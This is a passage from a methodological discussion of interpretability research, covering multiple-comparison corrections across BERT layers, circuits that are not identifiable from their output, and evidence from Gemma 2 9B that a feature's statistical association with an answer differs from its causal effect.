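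Twenty random networks are also too few to correct for the number of layers. BERT has 12 layers, so Bonferroni would need at least 239 random networks. With 20, Benjamini-Hochberg would find significant layers only if all 12 reached the minimum p-value. Recording only the best layer of each random network would avoid this problem, as it does for prompts.

The paper describes missing corrections as the easy part of the problem. A harder part is that several explanations can fit a model equally well. In the paper's simplest example, two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only the first component reproduces the behaviour perfectly, as does one with only the second, so both would pass, at any threshold, a test of whether they reproduce the output. To find out that the model uses both components, a researcher has to set one of them to a chosen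 value and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Guo, Li and Chen similarly show that a feature's association with an answer can differ from its effect on it. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35% of the time. After correction, their procedure selected 39 features for this task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed that probability, but setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 40%. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it is only an illustration.

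The evidence across four models is stronger. When removing a single feature had any effect, the model's gradient (how its output responds to a tiny change in the activations) correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases. A regression of the output on the feature's activation was correct in only 17% to 35%, probably in part because it used only the last token and predicted no change for features that were inactive there. A corrected p-value for the association can't show what steering or removing a feature will do, so a researcher who plans to do either has to test it.
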